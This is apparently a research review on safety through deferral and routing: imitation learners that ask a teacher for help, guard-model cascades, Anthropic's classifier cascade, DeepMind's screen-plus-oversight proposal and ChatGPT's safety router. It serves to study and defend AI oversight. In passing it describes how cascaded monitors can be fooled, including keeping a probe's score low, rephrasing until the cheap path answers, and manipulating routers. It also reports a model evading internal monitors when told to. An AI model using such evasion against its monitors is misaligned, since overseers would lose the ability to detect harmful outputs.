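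Ordinary distillation doesn't have this drawback, but it also lacks the guarantee. The usual training loss penalises a student heavily for giving a low probability to an action the teacher takes, but hardly at all for giving a small probability to one the teacher never takes. A student that gives such an action a probability of 1 in 10,000 adds only 0.0001 to its loss on that example.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows how training an imitator to earn rewards can become dangerous. In an unfamiliar situation, a Bayesian imitator that averages its models must give some probability to actions the teacher would never take, because it hasn't seen enough to rule them out. If developers then train the system to earn rewards, it can learn to exploit those actions, even under a penalty for departing from the imitator. The paper reports a mild version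 of this in a language model, Mixtral-8x7B. It proposes replacing the averaging imitator with the conservative one from 2022, which would avoid the problem in theory. Nobody could test this, because the conservative imitator takes too much computation to run without approximations that don't yet exist.

### Learning when one mistake is permanent

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, avoid Bayesian models altogether. Their agent receives an input at each step and either acts or asks the teacher, whom they call a mentor. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, which the agent never observes. Multiplying these probabilities over all T steps gives the chance of getting through the whole run safely, and the agent's regret is

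regret = teacher's chance of a safe run − agent's chance of a safe run

Standard learning theory requires only that the average loss per step shrink to zero, which is too weak here. An extra risk of one in a million per step leaves only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over a million steps. Plaut and colleagues want the total regret to approach zero as the number of steps, T, grows, while the agent asks for help on a shrinking share of steps.

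In general, any agent that asks for help on a shrinking share of steps provably has a worst-case regret that approaches 1. In the worst case, it is therefore nearly certain to cause a catastrophe that the teacher would have avoided.

The proof divides the range of inputs into many small sections. In each section, a coin flip decides which of two actions is safe, so the agent can't infer the answer in one section from the answer in another. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 questions to the teacher. The questions cover at most a tenth of the sections, so the agent has to guess on about 900,000 steps and gets half wrong. If each wrong action carries an average risk of one in 40,000, as the proof's construction allows, the agent's chance of a safe run is about one in 77,000, compared with 100% for the teacher.

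### Asking when an input is unfamiliar

Plaut and colleagues then show that an agent can succeed under three further assumptions.

The agent has to know a set of policies that includes the teacher's, and the set can't be too flexible. A common measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the set can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. It is 1 for policies of the form "approve anything above some threshold". A finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs are random enough not to concentrate too heavily on a few points. If an adversary can choose each input exactly, the set needs a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter condition that even the threshold policies don't meet.

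Local generalization is the assumption that an answer that is safe for one input is nearly as safe for a similar one. If the agent uses the teacher's answer for input *x*′ when it faces input *x*, the chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most L × distance(*x*, *x*′), for some fixed number L. For example, a doctor's advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should also suit a 3.1 mm spot. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, the assumption would hold only for a measure of distance that placed the two spots far apart. Such jumps are common in text, where adding "not" to a request can reverse the right answer.

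The agent also has to measure these distances correctly, so in effect it needs a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs.

Given these assumptions, the agent combines a learning rule called Hedge with a test for unfamiliar inputs. Hedge gives every policy a weight. With a fixed probability at each step, the agent asks the teacher and lowers the weights of the policies that were wrong. Otherwise it picks a policy at random according to the weights, and that policy proposes an action. The agent then looks for the nearest stored input for which the teacher chose that action. If that input is close enough to the current one, the agent acts; otherwise it asks the teacher and stores the new answer.

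Hedge keeps the number of wrong proposals low, and the distance test limits the harm each one can do. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an agent that takes a million steps with one-dimensional inputs makes about 100 mistakes. Each mistake occurs on an input within 0.0001 of one where the teacher chose the same action, so the total added risk is about 100 × 0.0001 × L, or 1% if L is 1.

The agent asks about 100,000 questions over the million steps, of which at most about 10,000 come from the distance test. The rest are random checks, as in Christiano's proposal, but at a rate of 10% instead of 0.001%. They are meant to stop the policies from repeating a mistake indefinitely.

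### The cost of more dimensions

In *n* dimensions, the number of questions grows as T to the power of (4*n* + 1)/(4*n* + 2), and the added risk shrinks as T to the power of −1/(2*n* + 1). More dimensions make both much worse, because the imitator needs many more stored answers to have one near every input.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) lowers the exponent for questions to (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2), but the added risk shrinks slightly more slowly, as T^(−1/(2*n* + 2)). The table applies both results to a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms and setting L to 1.

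| Dimensions | Questions (2024) | Added risk (2024) | Questions (2025) | Added risk (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.01 | 32,000 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 251,000 | 0.06 | 100,000 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 534,000 | 0.28 | 316,000 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 720,000 | 0.52 | 534,000 | 0.53 |

The risk figures are optimistic, since including the logarithm alone would multiply each by about 14 and push most above 1. In one dimension, the 2024 agent defers as often as the hybrid in the opening example and would save about 90% of the teacher's compute. In ten dimensions, it would save about 28%. Language models usually represent text with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. With 1,000, the formulas imply that both agents would ask for help on more than 99% of a million steps, although real queries may vary in far fewer directions.

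The 2025 paper also covers environments where actions determine what happens next and some changes are permanent. An agent there can avoid every disaster and still achieve nothing. The paper proves that its agent's average reward approaches the teacher's while the share of steps on which it asks for help falls to zero. The proof compares the agent with a teacher who started from the same point, so an agent that ruins its situation early can't count as successful by making the best of what remains.

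The authors say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, because part of it takes too much computation and reliably detecting unfamiliar inputs is an open problem. They expect that first training the agent on a set of the teacher's answers could greatly reduce the number of questions it asks, since it would no longer have to cover the whole range of inputs that way.

### Practical systems that ask when in doubt

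Robotics researchers have built simpler systems on the same principles. In *EnsembleDAgger*, Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018) trained several networks on the same expert's actions and measured uncertainty by how much the networks' outputs varied. When the uncertainty is above a threshold, the expert takes over. After each round of training, the networks also learn from what the expert would have done in the situations that arose.

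The paper compared this doubt rule with a discrepancy rule, which lets the novice act whenever its action is close to the expert's. In a simulated pendulum-balancing task, the discrepancy rule let the novice act in scattered and often dangerous positions where the novice and expert agreed by chance. The doubt rule let the novice act only in positions similar to those in its training data. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the doubt rule trained a better novice for the same loss of performance during training.

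The discrepancy rule also needs the expert's action at every step, so it can't reduce teacher calls. The doubt rule needs only the novice networks. In the opening example, running ten students instead of one on every query would raise the average from 101 units per query to 110, an acceptable increase. But the students could still share a mistake, especially if they all learned from the same teacher.

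EnsembleDAgger has no formal guarantee, and its designers had to choose the thresholds by hand. It also assumes that experts stay well away from danger, so that unfamiliar situations are the risky ones. Menda and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails in tasks where the expert often has to pass close to a dangerous state. For example, a surgeon's incision next to an artery could closely resemble the networks' training data and still leave no room for error.

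A recent experiment with language models shows the value of asking for help slightly too often. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) tested a rule that estimates accuracy at each level of confidence. Because the rule learns only from the queries it defers, it may never correct an early estimate that was too high, as in online cascade learning. Across 100 runs on mathematics problems with a small Qwen model, its deferral rate ranged from 15% to 31%, and its regret, a measure of avoidable loss, ranged from 11 to 10,658. The runs that deferred less had more regret. A more pessimistic rule, which used the low end of the plausible range for accuracy instead of the average, didn't have this problem.

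### What carries over to an amplified teacher

These theorems limit how much harm the student adds, but not how much the teacher does. A teacher that gives one harmful answer in 10 million has a 37% chance of getting through 10 million queries without one, and so does an imitator with no regret. Plaut, Zhu and Russell say that a high-stakes system needs a teacher who is almost always safe, and that if no such teacher exists, it may be better not to build the system. For an amplified teacher, task splitting has to actually provide the hoped-for safety, because deferral can only preserve it. For example, a student that perfectly imitated KataGo's search would lose its groups to the ring attack, as KataGo does.

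A student that defers to its teacher can sometimes outperform it. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues describe a 2019 result by Vanessa Kosoy in which the agent's reward can approach the best possible if the teacher takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. The result assumes a finite number of situations and a finite number of hypotheses for the agent to choose among.

The fairness condition in the 2022 theorem could fail in a deployed hybrid, because users can often tell which system answered. An attacker who notices that harmful requests get a slow refusal from the teacher could keep rephrasing them until a quick answer arrives. The attacker's next message then depends on which system answered the last one, so the theorem no longer applies.

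Iterated amplification also changes the teacher in every round, so the stored answers could be out of date after each one. Plaut, Zhu and Russell assume that the teacher's policy is fixed. The conservative imitator allows the teacher's behaviour to depend on everything that has happened so far, but one of the imitator's models would have to predict correctly how the teacher changes.

Amplification changes the questions as well as the teacher. Christiano has agreed with critics that it widens the range of questions a system faces, so developers need a guarantee for questions they can't yet sample. He considers providing one clearly hard, though easier than the whole problem of making AI safe. The need for this guarantee rules out some ways of relaxing the other assumptions. *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023), for example, doesn't assume that the true teacher is among the learner's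 models, but it requires the learner to be able to draw samples that cover every situation its policies might reach.

An imitator that can ask for help doesn't need those samples in advance, because it can ask about new questions as they arrive. But if the questions become twice as varied in each of *n* dimensions, the limit on how many times the 2024 agent asks for help because a question is unfamiliar grows by a factor of 2^*n*, or 1,024 in ten dimensions. The deferral rate could therefore stay high for as long as amplification keeps producing new kinds of questions.

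The teacher also has to be reliable on those new questions, and it uses the student to answer parts of them. Christiano proposes that the teacher split an unfamiliar question until every piece is familiar. If the teacher stops splitting too early, the student has to answer an unfamiliar subquestion within the teacher's tree. Deferring the original question has then only moved the risk to the subquestion, where nobody may be checking for it.

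## Routing requests for safety

The systems described so far mostly defer a query because the student might get it wrong. A system can also defer queries that look dangerous, even if the student would answer them fluently. In the opening example, the hybrid could come close to its teacher's safety while deferring few queries only if it had a rule for picking out the dangerous ones. Several companies and research groups have built such rules. Some use them to choose between a safety check that takes little compute and one that takes more, and others use them to choose which model answers the user.

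### Passing hard safety checks to a larger model

Many developers run a guard model alongside their language model. The guard reads the user's prompt, along with the response if there is one, and estimates the probability that the exchange is harmful. If the probability is above a threshold, the system blocks the exchange. Running a large guard on every query takes a lot of computation, so developers distill large guards into smaller ones, which are usually less accurate.

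In *SafeRoute*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) built a router that chooses between a small and a large guard model. Their main pair was Llama-Guard-3-1B and Llama-Guard-3-8B, which have about 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They ran both guards on labelled examples and called an example hard only if the small guard was wrong and the large one was right. In one hard example, the user asks for the quickest way to dispose of a body in the video game *Hitman*. The small guard called the exchange harmful, and the large one correctly called it safe. They counted all other examples as easy, including those that both guards got wrong, because switching to the large guard would not help.

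Hard examples are rare, so the researchers had a language model write seven paraphrases of each training example and labelled these in the same way. They then trained the router on roughly equal numbers of hard and easy examples. The table shows what a perfect router would achieve on 1,689 test examples. The F1 score combines the share of harmful exchanges that a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

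| Guard | F1 score | Checked by the large guard |
|---|---|---|
| Small only | 0.670 | 0% |
| Large only | 0.705 | 100% |
| Perfect choice between them | 0.810 | 5.1% |

The perfect router beats the large guard because the small guard is right on some examples that the large one gets wrong. If computation is proportional to the number of parameters, the perfect router would use about 1.4 units per query (1 + 0.051 × 8), about 82% less than the 8 units the large guard uses alone. However, only a router that already knew the correct labels could choose this well.

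The trained router is a small network that predicts which examples are hard from the small guard's internal state, so it adds little computation. Its F1 score for finding hard examples averaged 0.50 across six test sets. A simpler rule, which deferred to the large guard whenever the small guard put the probability of harm between about 11% and 89%, averaged 0.35. Recalibrating the small guard's probabilities first made that rule worse. Lee and colleagues point out that even perfectly calibrated probabilities from the small guard cannot predict whether the large guard would be right.

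On the test set in the table, the trained router scored 0.54. Assuming it missed as many hard examples as it deferred easy ones, it found about 47 of the 86 hard examples and needlessly sent about 39 easy ones to the large guard. The whole system was still about as accurate as the large guard alone, with less added delay than any of the rules based on the small guard's uncertainty. With Granite-Guardian-3-8B as the large guard instead, the router balanced speed and accuracy better than those rules on four of the six test sets.

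Lee and colleagues also prove a limit on how much worse their router can be than a perfect one:

extra loss ≤ M × √(share of wrong choices)

Here M measures how much the two guards' losses typically differ. The limit is not very informative at realistic error rates. A router that never deferred would choose wrongly on only 5.1% of the test examples, which gives a limit of 0.23 × M. By the estimate above, the trained router chooses wrongly on about 4.6%, which gives a limit of 0.21 × M.

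The definition of a hard example treats a harmless video game question that the small guard blocks the same as a dangerous request that it lets through. A router trained on these labels can therefore improve its score by fixing false alarms without catching any more dangerous requests. A developer who cared more about the dangerous requests could give them more weight in training.

The router partly learned which attacks fool the small guard. It called the large guard most often for an attack that uses persuasion techniques and less often for GCG, a well-known attack, probably because the small guard's training data included many GCG examples. A perfect router would have made the same distinction. A distilled guard may therefore need its teacher most for attacks that are new to it, but those attacks are also the least likely to be in the router's training data.

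### A cheap first check on every conversation

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers use a cascade to stop people from extracting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They are meant to withstand jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model past its safeguards. The original version had one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's output. It increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of real traffic. Attackers could also get past it by disguising the output so that it looked harmless to the output classifier, which didn't see the prompt.

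*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) first replaced the pair of classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads the response as the model writes it, in the context of the prompt. This was more robust but used 50% more compute. The researchers then added a first classifier that needs less compute. It screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to the exchange classifier. Because the first classifier only escalates exchanges and never refuses them, the researchers could set it to flag far more than a system could reasonably refuse.

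The first check used about a third as much compute as the second. By the earlier formula, the cascade uses an average of 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the second check on everything. The first check accounts for 77% of that average, so the researchers needed a first check that used much less compute to save more.

A linear probe takes the activations that the protected model already computes, multiplies them by learned weights and adds up the results. On a model the size of Gemma 3 27B, this takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations per token, some 21,000 times as many.

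The probe scores every token, but the training labels cover whole exchanges, and a harmful exchange can begin harmlessly. During training, the researchers therefore gave most weight to the tokens with the highest harm scores, so that the probe was not penalized for scoring a harmless opening as harmless. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens to prevent a single odd token from flagging the exchange.

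In the final system, the probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic. The second check combines the probe's score with that of a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, weighting the two nearly equally. Because the first check uses almost no computation, the average computation per request is about 0.055 of what it would be if the second check ran on everything. This is about an eighth of the earlier 0.43, which matches the reduction the paper reports. The table compares all four systems, with the older design's computation set at 100. A high-risk attack is one that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

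| System | Computation | Traffic refused | High-risk attacks found | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The final system uses about 40 times less computation than the exchange classifier, but not all of the reduction comes from the cascade. Computation fell by a factor of 5.4 when the researchers introduced the two classifiers, but a newer version of the more compute-intensive classifier alone would have reduced it by a factor of 3.

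The fall in refusals also has several causes. The paper compares the final 0.05% with the original 0.38%, but a later version of the older design had already reached 0.073%, and the final system refuses slightly more than the two systems before it. Out of a million exchanges, the probe escalates about 55,000 and the system refuses about 500, so the second check clears about 99% of the escalated exchanges, and users never notice those false alarms.

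The evidence on detection is weaker than the evidence on compute use. Testers spent about 1,700 hours attacking the final system and found one high-risk attack but no universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that could get detailed answers to all eight questions. But the comparison with the other systems rests on very few successful attacks. If the final system were no more robust than the oldest one, there would still be about a 15% chance of a result this good. The paid testers also found no universal jailbreak for the two-classifier cascade, but experts outside that programme later found one, with considerable effort and automated tools.

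The probe and the classifier together caught more attacks in a stored collection than either did alone. Their errors were also less alike than those of two separate classifiers, probably because the probe uses different information. This is encouraging for hybrids, since a teacher that makes the same mistakes as its student adds little. However, the classifier checks only the exchanges that the probe escalates, so an attack that keeps the probe's score low gets past both.

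Other companies use the same design. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI first uses a fast classifier to detect whether the topic is biology, then examines the exchange with a classifier that needs more compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper from Google, traces the idea to a 2001 method for recognising objects in images, which quickly discarded regions that clearly contained nothing of interest. It also cites a 2025 finding that a probe followed by a language model keeps most of the language model's ability to detect misuse while using little more compute than the probe alone.

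### Amplified oversight for flagged cases

In 2025, Google DeepMind proposed a similar division of labour for supervising AI systems that are too capable for people to check directly. A cheap screen would check everything a deployed system does, and a process called amplified oversight, which is far too expensive to run on everything, would examine only what the screen flagged. In one version of amplified oversight, two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's outputs to a judge, exposing mistakes the judge would have missed. The process can also break a hard question into easier ones that a person can supervise, as iterated amplification does.

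The fast screen needs high recall, meaning it flags nearly all the harmful cases. It can have low precision, meaning most of what it flags is harmless, because the slower process will clear the false alarms.

The same screen could work in a hybrid, with the teacher answering every flagged query. Suppose the costs and the teacher's rate of harmful answers are the same as in the opening example, and the student alone would give a harmful answer to one query in 100,000. If a nearly free screen flags 5.5% of all queries, as Anthropic's probe does, the hybrid costs about 94% less than using the teacher alone. The table shows how the harm depends on the screen's recall.

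| Share of the student's harmful answers that the screen flags | Harmful answers per million queries |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.02 |
| 99% | 0.11 |
| 90% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 5.0 |
| 5.5% (no better than chance) | 9.5 |
| Teacher answers everything | 0.1 |

With 99% recall, the hybrid is about as safe as its teacher and uses a small fraction of the compute. Recall is also much easier to test than the overall rate of harm. If the screen flags every one of about 300 harmful test answers, the tester can be 95% confident that it flags at least 99% of harmful answers. In the earlier example, showing directly that the student's kept answers are as safe as the teacher's took about 30 million answers. However, the 300 have to resemble the harmful answers the student will give in deployment, and the tester can only collect kinds of harm that somebody has already seen or thought of.

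In an online discussion of the proposal, a commenter objected that the low-compute screen would become too easy to fool once the supervised system was capable enough. A co-author agreed that the method could fail this way and that developers should watch for it. But he argued that critics can say of any alignment method that the system might become misaligned anyway and then evade every other defence. He thought a useful objection would need to explain in more detail why the screen would fail.

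That is a fair point about how to argue, but it gives no reason to expect the screen to work. In the table, the harm rises almost a hundredfold if the screen's recall falls from 99% to chance. Anthropic's tests don't settle the question, because they involved people trying to fool the probe from outside, whereas in the commenter's scenario the supervised model itself is trying to avoid detection. OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra sometimes evaded internal monitors when told to do so suggests the concern is realistic. A probe may be harder for a model to fool than a monitor that reads its text, because the model would have to control its internal activations as well as its words.

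The commenter also doubted the slower stage, which might use an earlier generation of AI as the judge. He expected each generation to be no better aligned than the one that judged it. The author thought alignment could either improve or worsen across generations. It could improve because a more capable model might be better at finding the inputs on which it would misbehave, and developers could then train its successor on them.

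The author expected amplified oversight to audit a deployed agent's actions after the fact, so developers would not have to stop the agent while the judge evaluated them. This avoids delays and works well for harms that developers can reverse or that only matter if repeated, but it would not prevent a single catastrophic action. To prevent one, the hybrid would have to hold back a flagged answer until the slower process had finished.

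### Sensitive conversations in ChatGPT

OpenAI has used routing for safety on a much larger scale. The Decoder's *OpenAI will add new safety features to ChatGPT after criticism* describes criticism of how ChatGPT responded to mental health emergencies. In September 2025, after this criticism, OpenAI said that GPT-5's router would soon also send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model such as GPT-5 Thinking, whichever model the user had chosen. It would do this, for example, when the system detected signs of acute distress. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) explains that reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently in the company's tests and were harder to manipulate.

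Later that month, users noticed that ChatGPT was switching models in the middle of conversations. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that OpenAI was testing a safety router, that it chose a model for each message, and that any switch was temporary. ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked. The Decoder noted that the router now covered any "sensitive or emotional topics", a much broader category than acute distress.

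Many paying users objected. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching* reported that they couldn't turn the router off and often couldn't tell when it had switched models. A subscriber complained in the OpenAI forum post *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?* that the conversation stayed on the more restricted model after a switch, which doesn't fit Turley's description.

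The complaints continued in November, when OpenAI invited questions about GPT-5.1 on Reddit and received more than 1,200 comments, most of them critical. According to The Decoder, users said that complaining about work or describing fictional violence in a game of Dungeons & Dragons could make the router switch models. Some asked why ChatGPT let them select a model if the router could override their choice. OpenAI replied that it had a lot of feedback to work on. The Decoder cautions that Reddit commenters are unusually engaged, and that most ChatGPT users never explore the choice of models.

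Some false alarms are unavoidable because sensitive conversations are so rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.01% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of these messages, but it doesn't publish the detector's error rates. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the messages with signs of suicidal thoughts or intent and wrongly flags 1% of all others. Out of a million messages, it would correctly flag 450 and wrongly flag about 10,000, which is about 22 false alarms for every correct flag.

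Sending about 1% of messages to a more expensive model would add little to OpenAI's computing costs. The bigger drawback is that some users with harmless messages get a different model from the one they chose. A false alarm at the first check in Anthropic's cascade only triggers another check, whereas a false alarm in OpenAI's router changes the answer, so users notice it. A second check before the switch could prevent many of these errors, but it would delay the response to someone in distress.

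In October 2025, OpenAI partly reversed the direction of the routing. After an update to ChatGPT's default model on October 3 (OpenAI, *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, 2025), sensitive messages went to the fast GPT-5 Instant if the user had selected automatic switching or a model that doesn't reason. OpenAI (2025) said this would provide help more quickly. According to a support document quoted by Digitpatrox, GPT-5 Instant now did as well as GPT-5 Thinking on these messages. In effect, OpenAI had taught the student to handle cases that had previously gone to the teacher.

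The company's own tests show large improvements. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, its automated graders rated 92% of the updated model's responses as acceptable, compared with 27% for the previous GPT-5 model. On difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the figure rose from 77% to 91%. Clinicians also compared the new model with GPT-4o and found that it gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable responses. These tests measure how well the model responds, not how often the router misses someone in distress. The standard for judging responses is also uncertain, since the clinicians agreed on only 71% to 77% of their ratings.

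The October change did not end all routing to reasoning models. In November, some Reddit users said a label on their answers showed that GPT-5.1 Thinking mini, a small reasoning model, had replaced the model they had chosen. OpenAI's release notes for October 2026 don't mention safety routing.

A router that considers each message separately can also miss a danger that builds up over time. OpenAI later addressed part of this problem with safety summaries, short notes about earlier warning signs. According to OpenAI, a later conversation may look harmless without this context. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes, and ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious concern.

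### Choosing a model for each request, or one model for all

If one model handles every sensitive request best, as OpenAI believed GPT-5 Instant did for many of its users, the router doesn't have to choose a model for each request. Bhatti and Vaddina, of the analytics company Quantiphi, examined how often choosing for each request reduces harm, using routers that read a request and select the model least likely to answer it harmfully. The models were independent systems from many developers, so none was the student or teacher of another, and the study measured harm rather than savings in computation.

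A router is useful only if it does better than always using the safest single model. Chen picks that model from the test results, which favours it over the router. To avoid this, Bhatti and Vaddina pick the model that caused the least harm on the training data and keep it fixed during the test. They call this baseline the honest pin.

Their main data came from HELM Safety, a public benchmark with results for 44 models on 393 harmful requests in seven categories, such as copyright. They formed random pools of two, three or five models, and one pool of all 44. To imitate the arrival of a new kind of dangerous request, they tested the router each time on whole categories left out of its training data. The table shows the average share of test requests that received a harmful answer.

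| Models in the pool | Best model chosen from the test results | Best model chosen from the training data | Router |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.7% | 23.0% | 22.3% |
| 3 | 12.8% | 19.5% | 18.1% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 16.2% | 13.9% |
| 44 | 0.0% | 11.3% | 8.2% |

The router seems to do harm at every pool size when compared with the model chosen from the test results. It is slightly better than the honest pin on average, but its median advantage is zero. In 82% to 91% of the tests on model pools, it sent every request to the same model as the honest pin. In a separate run with pools of two, it did so in 91.5% of the tests, and its entire average gain came from the other 8.5%.

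The way they tuned the router explains this result. For each request, it gives every model the score

score = λ × predicted harm on this request + (1 − λ) × average predicted harm

and chooses the model with the lowest score. Suppose models A and B have average predicted harm of 20% and 24%, but on one request the predictions are 30% for A and 22% for B. With λ = 1, the router considers only this request and chooses B. With λ = 0.2, A scores 22% and B scores 23.6%, so it chooses A. With λ = 0, it always chooses A.

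When Bhatti and Vaddina tuned λ on training data with categories held out, the best value was nearly always 0, because the predictions for individual requests were too unreliable to follow. Almost all of the router's average gain over the honest pin came from choosing a better single model rather than from matching models to requests. A perfect router would have reduced harm by about 8 percentage points in pools of two, but this router couldn't predict which requests would benefit from a different model.

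The router worked much better when the test requests came from the same categories as the training requests. On these requests, it beat even the model chosen from the test results, by an average of 1.5 to 3.6 points. Given a harmful and a harmless answer from the same model, it used the requests to identify the harmful one correctly about 86% of the time, compared with 65% on new categories and 50% for guessing. It had apparently learned which categories each model handles badly, which is of little use for new categories.

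The size of the effect varies widely. Bhatti and Vaddina compared how much the choice of baseline mattered when they held out categories and when they split the data randomly. They found a clear difference on three of seven safety datasets, using a test they had fixed in advance. The difference was large only on the HELM requests, where it fell from about 4 points to 1 when they removed the copyright category. The result for the full pool of 44 also depends heavily on which AI judge decided what was harmful, but the router mostly settled on one model under every judge.

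A router that reads only the user's request also can't react to a danger that appears later, whereas Anthropic's probe keeps checking while the model writes. On AgentDojo, which tests how agents handle malicious instructions they encounter while using tools, even a perfect router that chose the model before the agent started would have reduced harm by at most two points, partly because the safest model in the pool already failed very rarely. Attackers can also manipulate some routers by adding text to a request that changes which model the router chooses.

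Using one safe model for everything can mean refusing more harmless requests. Among the 44 models, the one that caused the least harm refused them about 1.6 times as often as the typical model.

Applying these results to a student and its teacher requires care. If the teacher is safer on nearly every kind of request, the fair baseline is to send it every request, and a router tuned only to minimise harm would do the same and save no computation. To save computation, the operator needs a screen that finds requests the student can answer safely. Such a screen could be checked by holding out categories, as these tests did. A developer could train it without any examples of one kind of danger, such as questions about explosives, and then measure how many of those questions it still sends to the teacher. Nobody can yet repeat this analysis on SafeRoute's published results, because Bhatti and Vaddina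 found that neither SafeRoute nor the two other safety-routing evaluations they located had released outcomes for individual requests.
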